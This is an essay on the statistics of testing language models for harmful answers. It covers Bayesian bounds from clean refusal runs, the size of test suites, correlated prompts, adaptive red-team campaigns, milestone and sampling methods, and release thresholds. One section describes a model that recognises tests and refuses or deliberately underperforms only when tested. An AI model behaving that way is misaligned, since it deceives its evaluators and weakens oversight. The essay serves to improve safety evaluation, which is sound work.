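If a model gives no harmful answers and the developer uses a uniform prior, bringing the probability of exceedance down to 5 per cent takes a number of independent trials equal to about three divided by the limit. That is roughly 300 trials for a limit of 1 per cent, 3,000 for 0.1 per cent and 30,000 for 0.01 per cent. The developer needs more if the prompts are related or the model gives even one harmful answer. More trials reduce only the uncertainty that comes from sampling. If the test cannot bring out the harm, even a million refusals may be little evidence of how often users will get harmful answers.

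### A test with no harmful answers

After *n* refusals in a row, a uniform prior gives a probability of (1 − *L*)^(*n* + 1) that the harm rate is above a limit *L*. Setting this equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives

*n* + 1 = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − *L*)

For a limit of 1 per cent, the right-hand side is 298.1. Rounding up to 299 and subtracting one gives 298 clean trials. The same calculation gives 2,994 trials for a limit of 0.1 per cent and 29,955 for 0.01 per cent. The rule of three gives nearly the same numbers, because ln 0.05 is close to −3 and ln(1 − *L*) is close to −*L* when the limit is low. An exact upper confidence bound needs one more trial in each case, because the uniform prior is equivalent to one extra refusal. Other priors can give very different numbers.

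If one of the 298 trials produces a harmful answer, the probability of exceedance is about 0.20 instead of 0.05. To bring it back to 0.05, the testers need 472 trials in total, with no further harmful answers. If there is a second harmful answer, they need 627 in total. With a limit of 0.1 per cent, one harmful answer raises the number of trials needed from 2,994 to about 4,740.

Acceptable models will often give a harmful answer during testing. A model with a harm rate of 0.3 per cent, less than a third of the limit, would give at least one in 298 trials about 59 per cent of the time. A developer who plans only enough trials for a test with no harmful answers should therefore expect to extend it. The posterior remains valid after an extension, whereas a significance test needs stopping rules fixed in advance.

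### How far does a clean test shift the odds?

Kaur sets a harder task, which is to distinguish an unacceptable harm rate from an acceptable one that is half as high. The likelihood ratio of a clean test is the probability of that result at the higher rate *p* divided by its probability at the lower rate:

[(1 − *p*) ÷ (1 − *p*/2)]^*n*

With 520 prompts and rates of 0.1 and 0.05 per cent, the ratio is 0.77. Someone who had thought the two rates equally likely would lower the probability of the higher one only from 50 to about 44 per cent. The table shows how many clean trials different aims require.

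| Aim of a clean test | Rate of 1% | Rate of 0.1% | Rate of 0.01% | Rate of 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of exceedance of 5%, uniform prior | 298 | 2,994 | 29,955 | 299,571 |
| A model at this rate passes less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Odds against this rate, compared with half of it, improve tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| The same odds improve a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

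A regulator who started with even odds that the model exceeds the threshold, and who thought a dangerous release a hundred times as bad as a needless delay, would need the number of trials in the last row.

The first row needs relatively few trials because the uniform prior puts most of its weight on very high harm rates, which a short test easily rules out. The 298 refusals in that row raise the odds of a 0.5 per cent harm rate over a 1 per cent rate by a factor of only about 4.5. A developer who is mainly worried about a model slightly over the limit should plan with the lower rows.

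Kaur also calculates a harm rate below which no feasible clean test would be informative. If testers can run at most 100,000 independent trials, a clean test cannot halve the odds of any harm rate below about 1 in 72,000. Kaur does not claim that any particular weapons risk falls below this rate, because nobody has measured the underlying rates well. For a risk that does, Kaur recommends that developers stop enlarging the benchmark and rely on other kinds of evidence.

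The ceiling of 100,000 trials is an assumption, and a realistic ceiling depends on how long a trial takes. 100,000 is far too high for hacking tasks that take hours, but may be too low for short questions. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) drew 10,000 answers to each of 313 harmful requests from each of five small models. That gave about three million answers per model, but they don't count as that many independent trials because they came from only 313 requests.

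### Can a clean test outweigh a failure?

Kaur finds that a test with no harmful answers can be stronger evidence than a single harmful answer. With 520 prompts, this is true when the higher of the two rates is above about 0.13 per cent. When that rate is 1 per cent, the clean test provides 1.4 times as much evidence on a logarithmic scale.

A single harmful answer can be evidence of safety. In 520 prompts, a model with a 1 per cent harm rate would give about five harmful answers, and one with half that rate would give two or three, so a single harmful answer favours the lower rate. It multiplies the odds of safety by about seven, while a clean test multiplies them by about fourteen. Kaur notes that one harmful answer points towards safety whenever the higher rate is above about 0.27 per cent. Only when the higher rate is between 0.13 and 0.27 per cent does one harmful answer suggest danger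 but shift the odds less than a clean test would. At 0.2 per cent, for instance, the clean test divides the odds of danger by 1.7, while one harmful answer multiplies them by 1.2.

At much lower rates, the failure nearly doubles the odds of the higher rate, however many prompts the testers sent, while a clean test hardly changes those odds. A reproducible harmful answer also shows that the model can give it, and no number of refusals can disprove that.

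### How large are existing test suites?

Kaur applied these calculations to eight widely used suites of test prompts. Seven had the 299 prompts needed for a result with no harmful answers to count as evidence against a harm rate of 1 per cent. None had enough for a rate of 0.1 per cent, as the largest had only 2,100. A model with that rate would give no harmful answers 59 per cent of the time on AdvBench, which has 520 harmful requests, and 73 per cent of the time on StrongREJECT, which has 313.

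Comparing two models takes many more prompts than checking one model against a limit. To detect a fall in the harm rate from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent with 80 per cent power, a developer would need about 3,700 prompts for each model. The eight suites' power to detect this fall ranged from 15 per cent for XSTest, with 250 prompts, to 59 per cent for SafetyBench, with 2,100 questions, and AdvBench had 23 per cent. If the original harm rate was 8 per cent, half of the suites had enough power to detect a halving. A developer who reports that a new model is "no worse" on one of these suites may have used too few prompts to detect an increase in harm.

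The eight suites do not all measure the same thing. XSTest's 250 harmless prompts check whether a model refuses too much, and SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions. Kaur included both because developers cite all eight suites in support of similar claims. The harm rates are also assumptions, since few developers publish real ones. Neither limitation changes the broad conclusion that suites of this size can provide useful information about harms that occur once in a hundred trials, but very little about harms that occur once in ten thousand.

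### When 300 prompts are worth fewer

When testers vary the wording of a few templates, the effective sample size is smaller than the number of prompts. The usual formula for it is

*n* ÷ [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ]

where *m* is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between answers within a template. A correlation of 0 means that the prompts are unrelated, and a correlation of 1 means that every version of a template gets the same result. With 30 templates, 10 versions of each and a correlation of 0.1, the 300 prompts are worth 300 ÷ 1.9, or about 158. With a correlation of 0.9 they are worth only 33, hardly more than the number of templates.

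Kaur warns that the reduced number is an approximation, and that testers should not put it into an exact confidence bound as if it were a count. In the example, a model with a harm rate of 1 per cent would refuse all 300 prompts about 5 per cent of the time if the prompts were independent. Replacing 300 with the reduced number, 158, raises that to 20 per cent. A beta-binomial model, which lets the harm rate vary between templates, gives 12 per cent for the same correlation. The reduced number is therefore too pessimistic here, but ignoring the templates is dangerous because it understates the chance that a harmful model refuses every prompt.

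A developer who can run more prompts should usually write new templates. Going from 10 versions of each of the 30 templates to 100 would make the test ten times as long but raise the effective sample size only from 158 to 275.

### One adaptive campaign is one trial

A skilled attacker studies each refusal and changes the next request accordingly, so each attempt depends on the ones before it. Kaur counts a whole campaign of such attempts as one trial, however many messages it contains. A second trial must start again with a different person or a fresh random seed, and with nothing carried over. A company that counted every message separately could report three failed campaigns as "300 refusals".

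One campaign can still provide as much evidence as thousands of prompts. Suppose it would succeed against 90 per cent of dangerous models and 10 per cent of acceptable ones. If it fails, the likelihood ratio is 0.1 ÷ 0.9, so the odds that the model is dangerous fall by a factor of nine. Testers using a fixed list would need about 4,400 independent prompts, none producing harm, to get the same shift if the harm rate were 0.1 per cent for dangerous models and 0.05 per cent for acceptable ones.

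The value of a failed campaign as evidence comes from the difference between the two success rates. If a campaign succeeded against 90 per cent of dangerous models and 85 per cent of acceptable ones, five failures would together provide less evidence than one failure of the better procedure. If it succeeded equally often against both, a failure would provide no evidence, so a high attack success rate is a poor reason to trust a test.

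Kaur invented these percentages for illustration, and real ones would be hard to obtain. Testers can estimate the success rate against dangerous models from a positive control, provided it resembles the model they are assessing. The success rate against acceptable models is harder to estimate, because someone first has to establish that a model is acceptable.

### Planning the test

Before testing, a developer should know how likely the model is to meet the success criterion. This probability, averaged over a prior for the true harm rate, is called Bayesian power. The FDA's draft guidance on Bayesian drug trials distinguishes the analysis prior, which is used in the final calculation, from the design prior, which describes the situations planners want to prepare for.

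Suppose the developer uses a uniform analysis prior and must show a probability of at most 5 per cent that the harm rate exceeds 1 per cent. With a uniform design prior as well, the chance of 298 refusals in a row would be only 1 in 299, because most models would be extremely harmful under that prior. A Beta(1, 999) design prior, with an average harm rate of 1 in 1,000, is more realistic for a model that has had safety training. With this prior, a test of 298 trials that allows no harmful answers has a Bayesian power of 77 per cent. A test of 472 trials that allows one harmful answer has 90 per cent, and a test of 627 that allows two has 94 per cent. The developer can weigh the extra trials against the chance of a delay.

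The FDA advises planners to try pessimistic design priors too. With a Beta(1, 99) prior, which averages 1 in 100, about 37 per cent of models are over the limit, and the 298-trial test would pass only a quarter of all models. Roughly 98 per cent of those that passed would be under the limit, which is the kind of figure the FDA calls the probability of a correct decision.

Whether to continue testing depends on whether any likely result would change the decision. If a model has refused 200 requests in a row, a uniform prior leaves a 13 per cent chance that its harm rate is above 1 per cent. Suppose the developer considers releasing a dangerous model ten times as bad as needlessly delaying a safe one. If a needless delay counts as a loss of 1, the expected loss is 1.33 from releasing now and 0.87 from waiting, so the developer should wait.

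Another 100 trials have a 67 per cent chance of producing no harmful answers. If they produce none, the probability of exceedance falls to about 5 per cent, and release then has a lower expected loss than delay. If they produce any, the decision to delay stands. Averaged over both outcomes, the extra trials reduce the expected loss from 0.87 to 0.56, where 1 is the loss from a needless delay. They are therefore worth running if the loss from running them is less than 0.31. Running only 20 extra trials would not help, because even with no harmful answers the probability would be 11 per cent, still too high for release.

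### Breaking a task into milestones

When each trial is a long task, even 300 trials may be impractical. Phuong, Aitchison and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, tested Google DeepMind's early Gemini models for abilities such as hacking and self-proliferation. They divided some tasks into steps, called milestones, and started the AI agent at each step as if it had completed the earlier ones. They then multiplied the estimated success rates for the steps to estimate the success rate for the whole task.

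On one task with four milestones, the agent failed all ten attempts at each. Using uniform priors, Phuong and colleagues put the upper end of a one-sided 97.5 per cent credible interval for the probability of completing the whole task below 1 in 2,700. Forty failed attempts at the whole task would have given an upper end of about 1 in 12. The lower figure comes almost entirely from the assumption that the agent must pass every milestone in the given order.

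Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, tested the milestone method on ten tasks that models could sometimes complete, with 100 attempts at each task and each milestone. When they counted only successes that went through the milestones in order, the true rate was inside the 97.5 per cent interval for nine of the ten tasks. When they counted any correct final answer, the true rate was outside the interval for seven tasks, and the method consistently gave estimates that were too low because the agents had found other routes. For dangerous abilities, underestimating is the worse error, since an attacker can use a success reached by any route.

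When the agent could not pass a milestone, Phuong and colleagues had a human expert read several possible next actions, ranked by the probability the model assigned them, and choose the first that looked useful. Each choice at least halved the estimated success rate, and actions further down the list reduced it more. Even a model that needed no help over ten steps would have received an estimate of about 1 in 1,000. Højmark and colleagues found that the estimates had little relation to the true success rates and were always too low.

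Even a correct estimate for one attempt does not give the risk from an agent that keeps trying. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the record of ten failures at each of four milestones. They calculated how many attempts at individual milestones an agent could make before its chance of completing the task might exceed 1 per cent, at 97.5 per cent confidence. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, the limit is 169 attempts, or 185 with a computer-assisted proof. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the limit is only ten.

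Both results assume that the agent is never more likely to pass a milestone in real use than in the test, whatever has happened before. The record cannot confirm this. An agent might learn from its failures, or the same hidden factor might decide several steps at once. If the agent can pass every milestone in 10 per cent of campaigns and none in the rest, its chance of passing two milestones is 10 per cent, but multiplying the separate rates would give 1 per cent.

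### Extrapolating from many sampled answers

A simple count of refusals doesn't show how likely the model is to answer each request. A model that refuses two requests once each may have a 1 in 100 chance of answering one of them and a 1 in 100,000 chance of answering the other. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate this chance for every request in a test set, then use the ten highest values to predict the highest value in a much larger set.

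They convert each probability *p* to a score, −ln(−ln *p*), because the highest scores tend to rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of requests. Suppose the riskiest request in 100 has a 0.06 per cent chance of drawing a harmful answer, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a 0.4 per cent chance. Their scores are about −2.0 and −1.7. Extending the line to 100,000 requests gives a score of −1.1, which corresponds to a chance of about 5 per cent.

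For misuse involving chemical and biological substances, Jones and colleagues used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, and 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. Across all the sizes they tried, 72 per cent were that close, and the average error on a logarithmic scale was a factor of about 50, so some of the misses were very large. About a third of the forecasts were too low, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

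Most of these forecasts concerned the probability that a model would produce one fixed harmful sentence, which researchers can calculate without sampling any answers. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled real answers and searched them for telltale words. In 75 per cent of cases, they correctly predicted whether the riskiest request would work more than half the time. They never forecast beyond a thousandfold increase in the number of requests, and they drew the small and large sets of requests from the same source. The method is useful for estimating the effect of more requests, but it doesn't account for new kinds of request.

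### Sampling from an altered model

Importance sampling makes harmful answers more common and then corrects for the change. Angell and colleagues altered a model's internal activity to make it more likely to answer harmful requests. For each harmful answer, they calculated the probability that the original model would give exactly that text. If 50 of 500 answers from the altered model are harmful, and the original model is a thousand times less likely to give each of them, the estimated harm rate is 50/500 × 1/1,000, or 1 in 10,000.

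Angell and colleagues' estimates matched those from ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and 500 answers were enough to estimate rates of around 1 in 10,000. The method requires access to the model's weights, and its results depend on the AI judge that decides which answers are harmful. They had only 10,000 ordinary answers per request to compare with, so they could not directly check estimates of much lower rates.

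Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, went further by training an altered copy of the model, without any examples of the rare event. They tested the method on more than 300 events whose probabilities they could establish independently, some as rare as 1 in a billion. In the setting that was easiest to verify, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, with training included, for events rarer than 1 in 10 million.

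The models were small, however, with at most 2.6 billion parameters, and many of the events were simple, such as the appearance of particular words. The main danger with importance sampling is that the altered model may find some routes to the harm and miss others. The estimate will then usually be too low, and the sample may not reveal the error. Even where the method worked well, 5 per cent of the estimates for the rarest events on one model were wrong by a factor of about 16 or more. With that much error, an estimate of 1 in 10 million would not reliably show that the true probability was below a limit of 1 in a million. To calculate a probability of exceedance, a developer would have to include this error in the posterior, because the beta formula for simple counts does not apply.

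All of these methods also keep the request fixed or draw it from a known source. They help with rare answers, while a developer may be more worried about rare requests.

### Weak elicitation

Suppose a model refuses every plain request for dangerous information but answers 5 per cent of them when a user adds a well-designed jailbreak. After 30,000 plain refusals, the developer could report that the harm rate is very probably below 0.01 per cent. That would be true of plain requests, but the rate for users with the jailbreak, who matter most, would be 500 times that limit. Testing another 30,000 plain requests would make the developer more confident without revealing the error.

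Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, describe a similar problem with a mathematical model. They place dangerous abilities on a scale of severity and give the tests a sensitivity at each point on it. The chance of noticing that an AI system has crossed a threshold is

1 − exp(−*S*)

where *S* is the total sensitivity between the threshold and the system's true level. If the sensitivity is 1 per unit of severity, testers have a 39 per cent chance of noticing a system half a unit past the threshold and an 86 per cent chance of noticing one that is two units past it. If no test works above the threshold, the chance is zero, however capable the system becomes. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing investment between tests for the most severe abilities and tests just beyond what current systems can do. Their sensitivities are assumptions,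 so the model helps with planning but cannot say how good any existing test is.

### A model that behaves differently when tested

A model that recognises a test may refuse requests it would otherwise answer, or deliberately perform badly. Its refusals are then no longer independent evidence. If the model in effect adopts one policy for everything that looks like a test, 10,000 refusals are repeated observations of that policy.

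Kaur argues that the total evidence from all such tests cannot exceed what the policy itself reveals about the model. Switching from prompts to campaigns would not remove this limit if the model recognised both. Testers who practise on a model known to be dangerous will overestimate how often their procedure detects danger if that model does not hide its ability and the new one does. To make progress, testers need situations that the model cannot distinguish from real use, or evidence that does not depend on its cooperation.

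### Test prompts unlike real use

A test that finds no harmful answers puts an upper bound on the harm rate only for the kinds of request it included. If the testers left out a kind that makes up 1 per cent of real requests, and the model gives harmful answers to 30 per cent of those, its overall harm rate is at least 0.3 per cent. More trials with the other kinds of request would not reveal this, however many the model refused.

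Kaur compared AdvBench and another suite, HarmBench, with 9,089 real user requests. On two measures of similarity, the test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real requests. This does not prove that the suites are poor tests of misuse, because the real requests came from ordinary users and a good collection of attacks should differ from ordinary use. No large public collection of real attacks exists for comparison, and Kaur considers building one more urgent than enlarging the existing suites.

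Small changes in wording can greatly change the chance of a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had another AI model reword harmful requests 25 times each, without trying to get around the safety training. One request about spreading xenophobia had an estimated chance of about 1 in a million of drawing a harmful answer from Phi-4, a small Microsoft model. For the riskiest of its 25 rewordings, the estimate was 19 per cent. This is a selected, extreme example, but shifts of several orders of magnitude were common. Ten million trials of the original wording would have measured its risk precisely without revealing the much higher risk of the rewording.

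Angell and colleagues estimated the risk of 30 per cent of these rewordings and could then predict quite well how often very risky ones would appear among the rest. Testers can therefore learn about requests they have not tried, as long as those requests come from the same source as the ones they have tried.

### A test that may be blind

A developer can include these doubts in the probability of exceedance. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance, before testing, that a model is over its limit. Independently, there is a 10 per cent chance that the test is blind, meaning that it would never bring out the harm. Suppose too that an acceptable model would always pass. An endless run of refusals then has two possible explanations: the model is acceptable, which had a probability of 0.80, or it is over the limit and the test is blind, which had a probability of 0.20 × 0.10, or 0.02. The probability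 that the model is over the limit is

0.02 ÷ (0.80 + 0.02) = 0.024

More refusals cannot reduce the probability below 2.4 per cent. The table shows how it approaches that floor if a model over the limit has a harm rate of 1 per cent. The last column differs only in assuming that an acceptable model gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 trials when the test works.

| Clean trials | Test certainly works | 10% chance of a blind test | Same, but acceptable models have a rate of 0.1% |
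|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 100 | 8.4% | 9.7% | 10.5% |
| 300 | 1.2% | 3.5% | 4.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.001% | 2.4% | 5.5% |
| 10,000 | Practically zero | 2.4% | 20% |

In the last column, a run of 10,000 trials with no harmful answers suggests that the test cannot detect them, because even an acceptable model should have given about ten. The developer is then back at the original 20 per cent, having learned nothing about the model.

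If the developer needed a probability below 1 per cent, no number of clean trials would be enough under either assumption about blindness. Improving the test would help more. In the simpler case, where acceptable models always pass, reducing the chance of blindness from 10 to 2 per cent lowers the floor from 2.4 to 0.5 per cent. Adding a second test with an independent 10 per cent chance of blindness instead lowers it to about 0.25 per cent. But if both tests are blind for the same reason, because the model recognises them and behaves well in each, the floor stays at 2.4 per cent.

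## At what probability should a developer act, and who should set the rule?

A developer should delay a model or add safeguards when the probability that it exceeds the danger threshold is above 1/(1 + *L*), where *L* is the loss ratio. If releasing a dangerous model is 100 times as bad as needlessly delaying a safe one, this cut-off is about 1 per cent. In the invented test, 6 harmful answers to 200 requests left a 12 per cent probability that the harm rate was above 1 in 20, so the developer should act even though the model is probably under the limit. Somebody has to choose the loss ratio, and a company that wants to release its model has a reason to choose a low one.

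### From the loss ratio to a cut-off

Count a needless delay as a loss of 1 and the release of a dangerous model as a loss of *L*. If the probability of exceedance is *q*, releasing the model has an expected loss of *q* × *L*, and delaying it has an expected loss of 1 − *q*. Delay is better when

*q* × *L* > 1 − *q*, which means *q* > 1/(1 + *L*)

With *q* = 0.12 and *L* = 100, the expected loss is 12 from release and 0.88 from delay. The two losses are equal when *L* is about 7.3, so anyone who thinks a dangerous release is more than about seven times as bad as a needless delay should hold this model back.

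For several loss ratios, the table shows the cut-off and the largest number of harmful answers out of 200 that a model could give and still pass, assuming a uniform prior.

| Loss ratio | Action cut-off | Most harmful answers allowed in 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 9 |
| 2 | 33% | 8 |
| 10 | 9.1% | 5 |
| 100 | 0.99% | 3 |
| 1,000 | 0.10% | 1 |

People who disagree about the loss ratio by a factor of ten may therefore disagree about the pass mark by only two answers. The model with six harmful answers would have to refuse 87 more requests in a row to get under the 1 per cent cut-off. A model with a true harm rate of 3 per cent would do that only about 7 per cent of the time.

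Kaur applies the same rule to the strength of the evidence. A probability of 1/(1 + *L*) is the same as odds of 1 to *L*, and the odds after a test are the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio. The developer can therefore release the model only if the likelihood ratio is at most

1 ÷ (*L* × prior odds of danger)

Suppose a model's harm rate is either a dangerous 1 per cent or an acceptable 0.5 per cent, and the loss ratio is 100. Someone who starts with a 50 per cent probability of danger needs 915 trials without a harmful answer. Someone who starts at 10 per cent needs 478, and someone who starts at 90 per cent needs 1,351.

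In the invented test, the uniform prior gave odds of 19 to 1 that the rate was over 5 per cent. The results lowered the odds to about 1 to 7, a 138-fold reduction. Reaching 1 to 100 would have required a 1,900-fold reduction.

### Equal probabilities, unequal harm

The rule above counts every model over the limit as equally bad, so a harm rate of 5.1 per cent carries the same loss as one of 60 per cent. Two models can have the same probability of exceeding the limit even though one is far more dangerous. Suppose both models below probably have a harm rate of 3 per cent. If Model A is worse than that, it is only slightly over the limit, but Model B might have a weakness that lets users get past most of its refusals.

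| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Harm rate with 88% probability | 3% | 3% |
| Harm rate with 12% probability | 6% | 60% |
| Probability that the rate is over 5% | 12% | 12% |
| Probability that the rate is over 10% | 0% | 12% |
| Expected harmful answers above the limit, per 1,000 restricted requests | 1.2 | 66 |

The last row is the probability of exceeding the threshold multiplied by the size of the excess. For Model B, that is 0.12 × (600 − 50), or 66.

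Suppose each expected harmful answer above the limit counts as a loss of 1, and a needless delay as a loss of 10. Delaying either model has an expected loss of 8.8. Releasing Model A has an expected loss of 1.2, so the developer should release it. Releasing Model B has an expected loss of 66, so the developer should hold it back. Releasing a third model with only a 3 per cent chance of a 60 per cent harm rate would have an expected loss of 16.5, so the developer should hold it back too, even though it is only a quarter as likely as Model A to exceed the limit.

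The area under the acceptability curve to the right of the limit equals the expected excess over the limit. In the invented test, this is about 0.1 percentage points, or one extra harmful answer per 1,000 restricted requests. If that model is over the limit, its average harm rate is about 5.9 per cent, much more like Model A than Model B. A loss ratio of 100 may be too high for such a small breach, unless harm jumps at 5 per cent.

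The probability at one limit is enough when any breach would do about the same damage, for example when the limit marks whether a model can complete a dangerous task at all. If harm grows with the rate, the developer should also report the expected harm. When nobody can put a credible value on the harm, as is often the case, the developer can at least report the probability at several limits. In the invented test, the probability that the rate exceeds 10 per cent is only about 1 in 7,000, which would reassure a regulator mainly worried about a large breach. Health economists address the same weakness by reporting the expected value of perfect information beside the curve.

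### The FDA's criterion for drugs

Drug regulators have begun to write rules of this kind. In its January 2026 draft guidance on Bayesian trials, the FDA describes a typical criterion for success as

Pr(*d* > *a*) > *c*

Here *d* is the true effect of the drug, *a* is the smallest effect that counts as beneficial, and *c* is the probability required. For a harm rate, the developer would have to show that the probability that the rate is below the limit is greater than *c*, and would have to act if the probability that it exceeds the limit is 1 − *c* or more. The draft describes three ways to choose *a* and *c*.

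The company can choose *a* and *c* to match a false-positive rate, usually 2.5 per cent. It sets *a* at zero, or at the margin of a non-inferiority test, and then finds the *c* that gives that rate by algebra or simulation. In the invented test, with a uniform prior, a *c* of 0.975 would allow three harmful answers in 200, and a model exactly at the limit would pass 0.9 per cent of the time. Lowering *c* to 0.97 would allow a fourth harmful answer and raise the pass rate to 2.6 per cent, just over the target.

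A company can instead read the probability directly, if its prior accurately summarises what people knew before the trial. If a drug has a 0.98 probability of working, the company and the agency decide whether the 0.02 probability that it doesn't work is small enough for that disease.

The remaining approach is to weigh losses, as in the formula with *L*. The company chooses the criterion that minimises the expected loss from approving a drug that doesn't work or rejecting one that does, and it can also count side effects. Witold Więcek (2026), in *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials*, welcomed this option but noted that the guidance covers it in a single, very general paragraph, and found it hard to imagine anyone confidently building a trial around it.

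The choice of approach matters most when the prior is informative. With the Beta(1, 99) prior from the earlier example, the invented test gave a probability of exceedance of about 0.007, so the model would pass even with a loss ratio of 100. But a model exactly at the limit would pass 12 per cent of the time. The direct reading is correct if the prior is right, but if the prior is wrong, the 12 per cent measures how much protection the public would lose.

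In *FDA Draft Guidance for the Use of Bayesian Methods in Clinical Trials* (March 2026), Gelman, van Zwet and Więcek write that the FDA no longer insists on controlling false positives when the prior is informative, and they call this a major break with the past. They see the logic of the change, because the false-positive rate is usually calculated by assuming that the drug has no effect, which good prior evidence may already make implausible. The argument is weaker for AI, because evidence from earlier models rarely rules out that a new model is just over the limit. A regulator should therefore still ask how often such a model would pass.

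The FDA does not appear to have finalised the guidance by early December 2026. Most commenters supported it but wanted more detail. *Industry asks FDA to affirm Bayesian methods guidance applies broadly to drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that BIO, a biotechnology trade group, asked when companies must match a false-positive rate and when they may use another approach. The cancer research association AACR (2026) asked much the same and wanted advice on setting cut-offs for early looks at the data. PhRMA, the drug industry's trade group, worried that heavy documentation would discourage companies from using priors, even those that add almost no information.

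An AI regulator would face these practical problems too. One reader of Więcek's post pointed out that when false-positive rates are not the standard, the agency and each company must agree on priors and losses, which is almost entirely new. The agency would also have to treat companies consistently as its reviewers changed.

### From a harm rate to a risk threshold

A limit of 1 in 20 needs a justification in terms of harm to the public. Koessler and colleagues suggest that a regulator or company first decide how much risk is acceptable, then build a risk model that traces the steps from an AI model's abilities to the harm, and use it to find the level of ability at which the risk would become too high.

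Suppose a regulator will accept an extra 1 in 10,000 chance per year of a serious attack. Analysts estimate that determined attackers will send the model 1,000 restricted requests a year, and that each harmful answer adds a 1 in 500,000 chance of a successful attack. At a harm rate of 5 per cent, the model would give 50 harmful answers a year and add a risk of 50 ÷ 500,000, or 1 in 10,000, so the limit on the harm rate would be 5 per cent. If each harmful answer instead added a 1 in 50,000 chance, the limit would be 0.5 per cent.

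All these figures are invented, but they show that most of the uncertainty is about how much one harmful answer helps an attacker. Experts could easily disagree about that by a factor of 100, while the 200 requests narrow the harm rate to roughly 1.4 to 6.3 per cent. More testing would reduce only the uncertainty about the harm rate.

If AI developers set separate limits for biology, chemistry and cyberattacks, somebody should also check that the combined risk is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues describe how American regulators once limited the risk from rocket launches to 30 in a million each for debris, toxic gas and blast. The regulators later replaced these with one limit of 1 in 10,000 for all three together, which is about the same total.

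Bayesian networks can make such a chain of estimates explicit. A network consists of variables, such as the quality of a phishing email or the strength of the victim's defences, and probabilities that describe how each affects the next. Suppose there is a 70 per cent chance that a model can write expert-quality phishing emails. An attack succeeds 30 per cent of the time if it can, and 10 per cent of the time otherwise. The overall chance of success is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.1, or 24 per cent. If a new test raises the first figure to 90 per cent, the overall chance rises to 28 per cent.

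In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) recommend this method because most developers' cyber thresholds are yes-or-no cut-offs with no probabilities attached. Where data are scarce, they would use expert estimates and weight each one as if it came from a certain number of real observations, so that later data can outweigh the estimates. They illustrate the approach with phishing and do not propose a definite threshold.

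*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) extends the calculation to financial losses. Its networks combine benchmark scores with expert estimates of how likely an attacker is to succeed at each step, given success at the previous one. They produce a distribution of expected annual losses for attackers using the best current AI and for those using a model that has reached the top of the benchmarks. Such an estimate could help a regulator choose a loss ratio because it is in the same units as the cost of a delay.

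There are good reasons to doubt the risk estimates. Koessler and colleagues point out that there are few past incidents to learn from, rare disasters are hard to estimate in any industry, and a risk model may omit a route to harm that nobody has thought of. A network also can't correct an expert's mistaken belief about how attackers behave. Koessler and colleagues therefore want risk estimates to inform capability thresholds without determining them. A company might keep a threshold that the estimates suggest is too lenient if it has good reason to distrust them.

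A less demanding use of an estimate is to trigger a further step. Britain's nuclear regulator considers a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year, and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between those limits, companies in many industries must reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable. An AI developer whose estimate fell in such a middle range might have to run more tests, or notify its board or a regulator, who could veto the release. An error in the estimate would then do less harm, because no single number would decide the release.

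### Fixing the rule before the test

A cut-off offers little protection if the developer can choose it after seeing the result. Before the test, the developer should therefore write down the limit, the prompts and scoring rule, the prior, the loss ratio or cut-off, when testing will stop, and what will happen if the model fails. Kaur recommends publishing the categories of harm, the rates the test should detect, the sampling plan and the decision criteria before any decision to release.

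Gelman and colleagues want companies to agree on success criteria in advance, but also to check the prior and the model of the data when the results arrive, and to revise them if necessary. In an AI test, the testers might find that answers to related prompts are much more alike than they assumed. The developer should then publish both the planned and the revised analysis, so that readers can see whether the revision changed the decision.

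### Testing until the result looks good

Statisticians disagree about whether a Bayesian needs to correct for looking at the data repeatedly. Harrell, who advises the FDA on statistics, argues in *Goal-Driven Flexible Bayesian Design* that no correction is necessary, because each posterior uses all the data so far and replaces the one before it. Harrell compared a Bayesian design with a frequentist one that corrected for repeated looks, and found that the frequentist design needed more than twice as many patients on average.

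The frequentist objection concerns models close to the limit. Suppose the limit is a 1 per cent harm rate, the prior is uniform, and the developer stops testing as soon as the probability that the model exceeds the limit falls to 5 per cent. This happens after 298 requests with no harmful answers, 472 with one, or 627 with two. A model with a true harm rate of exactly 1 per cent would have a 5.0 per cent chance of passing at the first of these points, 7.6 per cent by the second and 9.4 per cent by the third, and it would be certain to pass eventually if testing continued indefinitely.

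Harrell's claim is still correct if the prior describes the mix of models that developers test. In that case, no more than about 5 per cent of the models that pass will be over the limit, whenever the testing stopped. Models very close to the limit pass too often, but they are a small part of that mix and are barely over the limit. For a model with a harm rate of 2 per cent, the extra looks raise the chance of passing only from 0.24 to 0.30 per cent.

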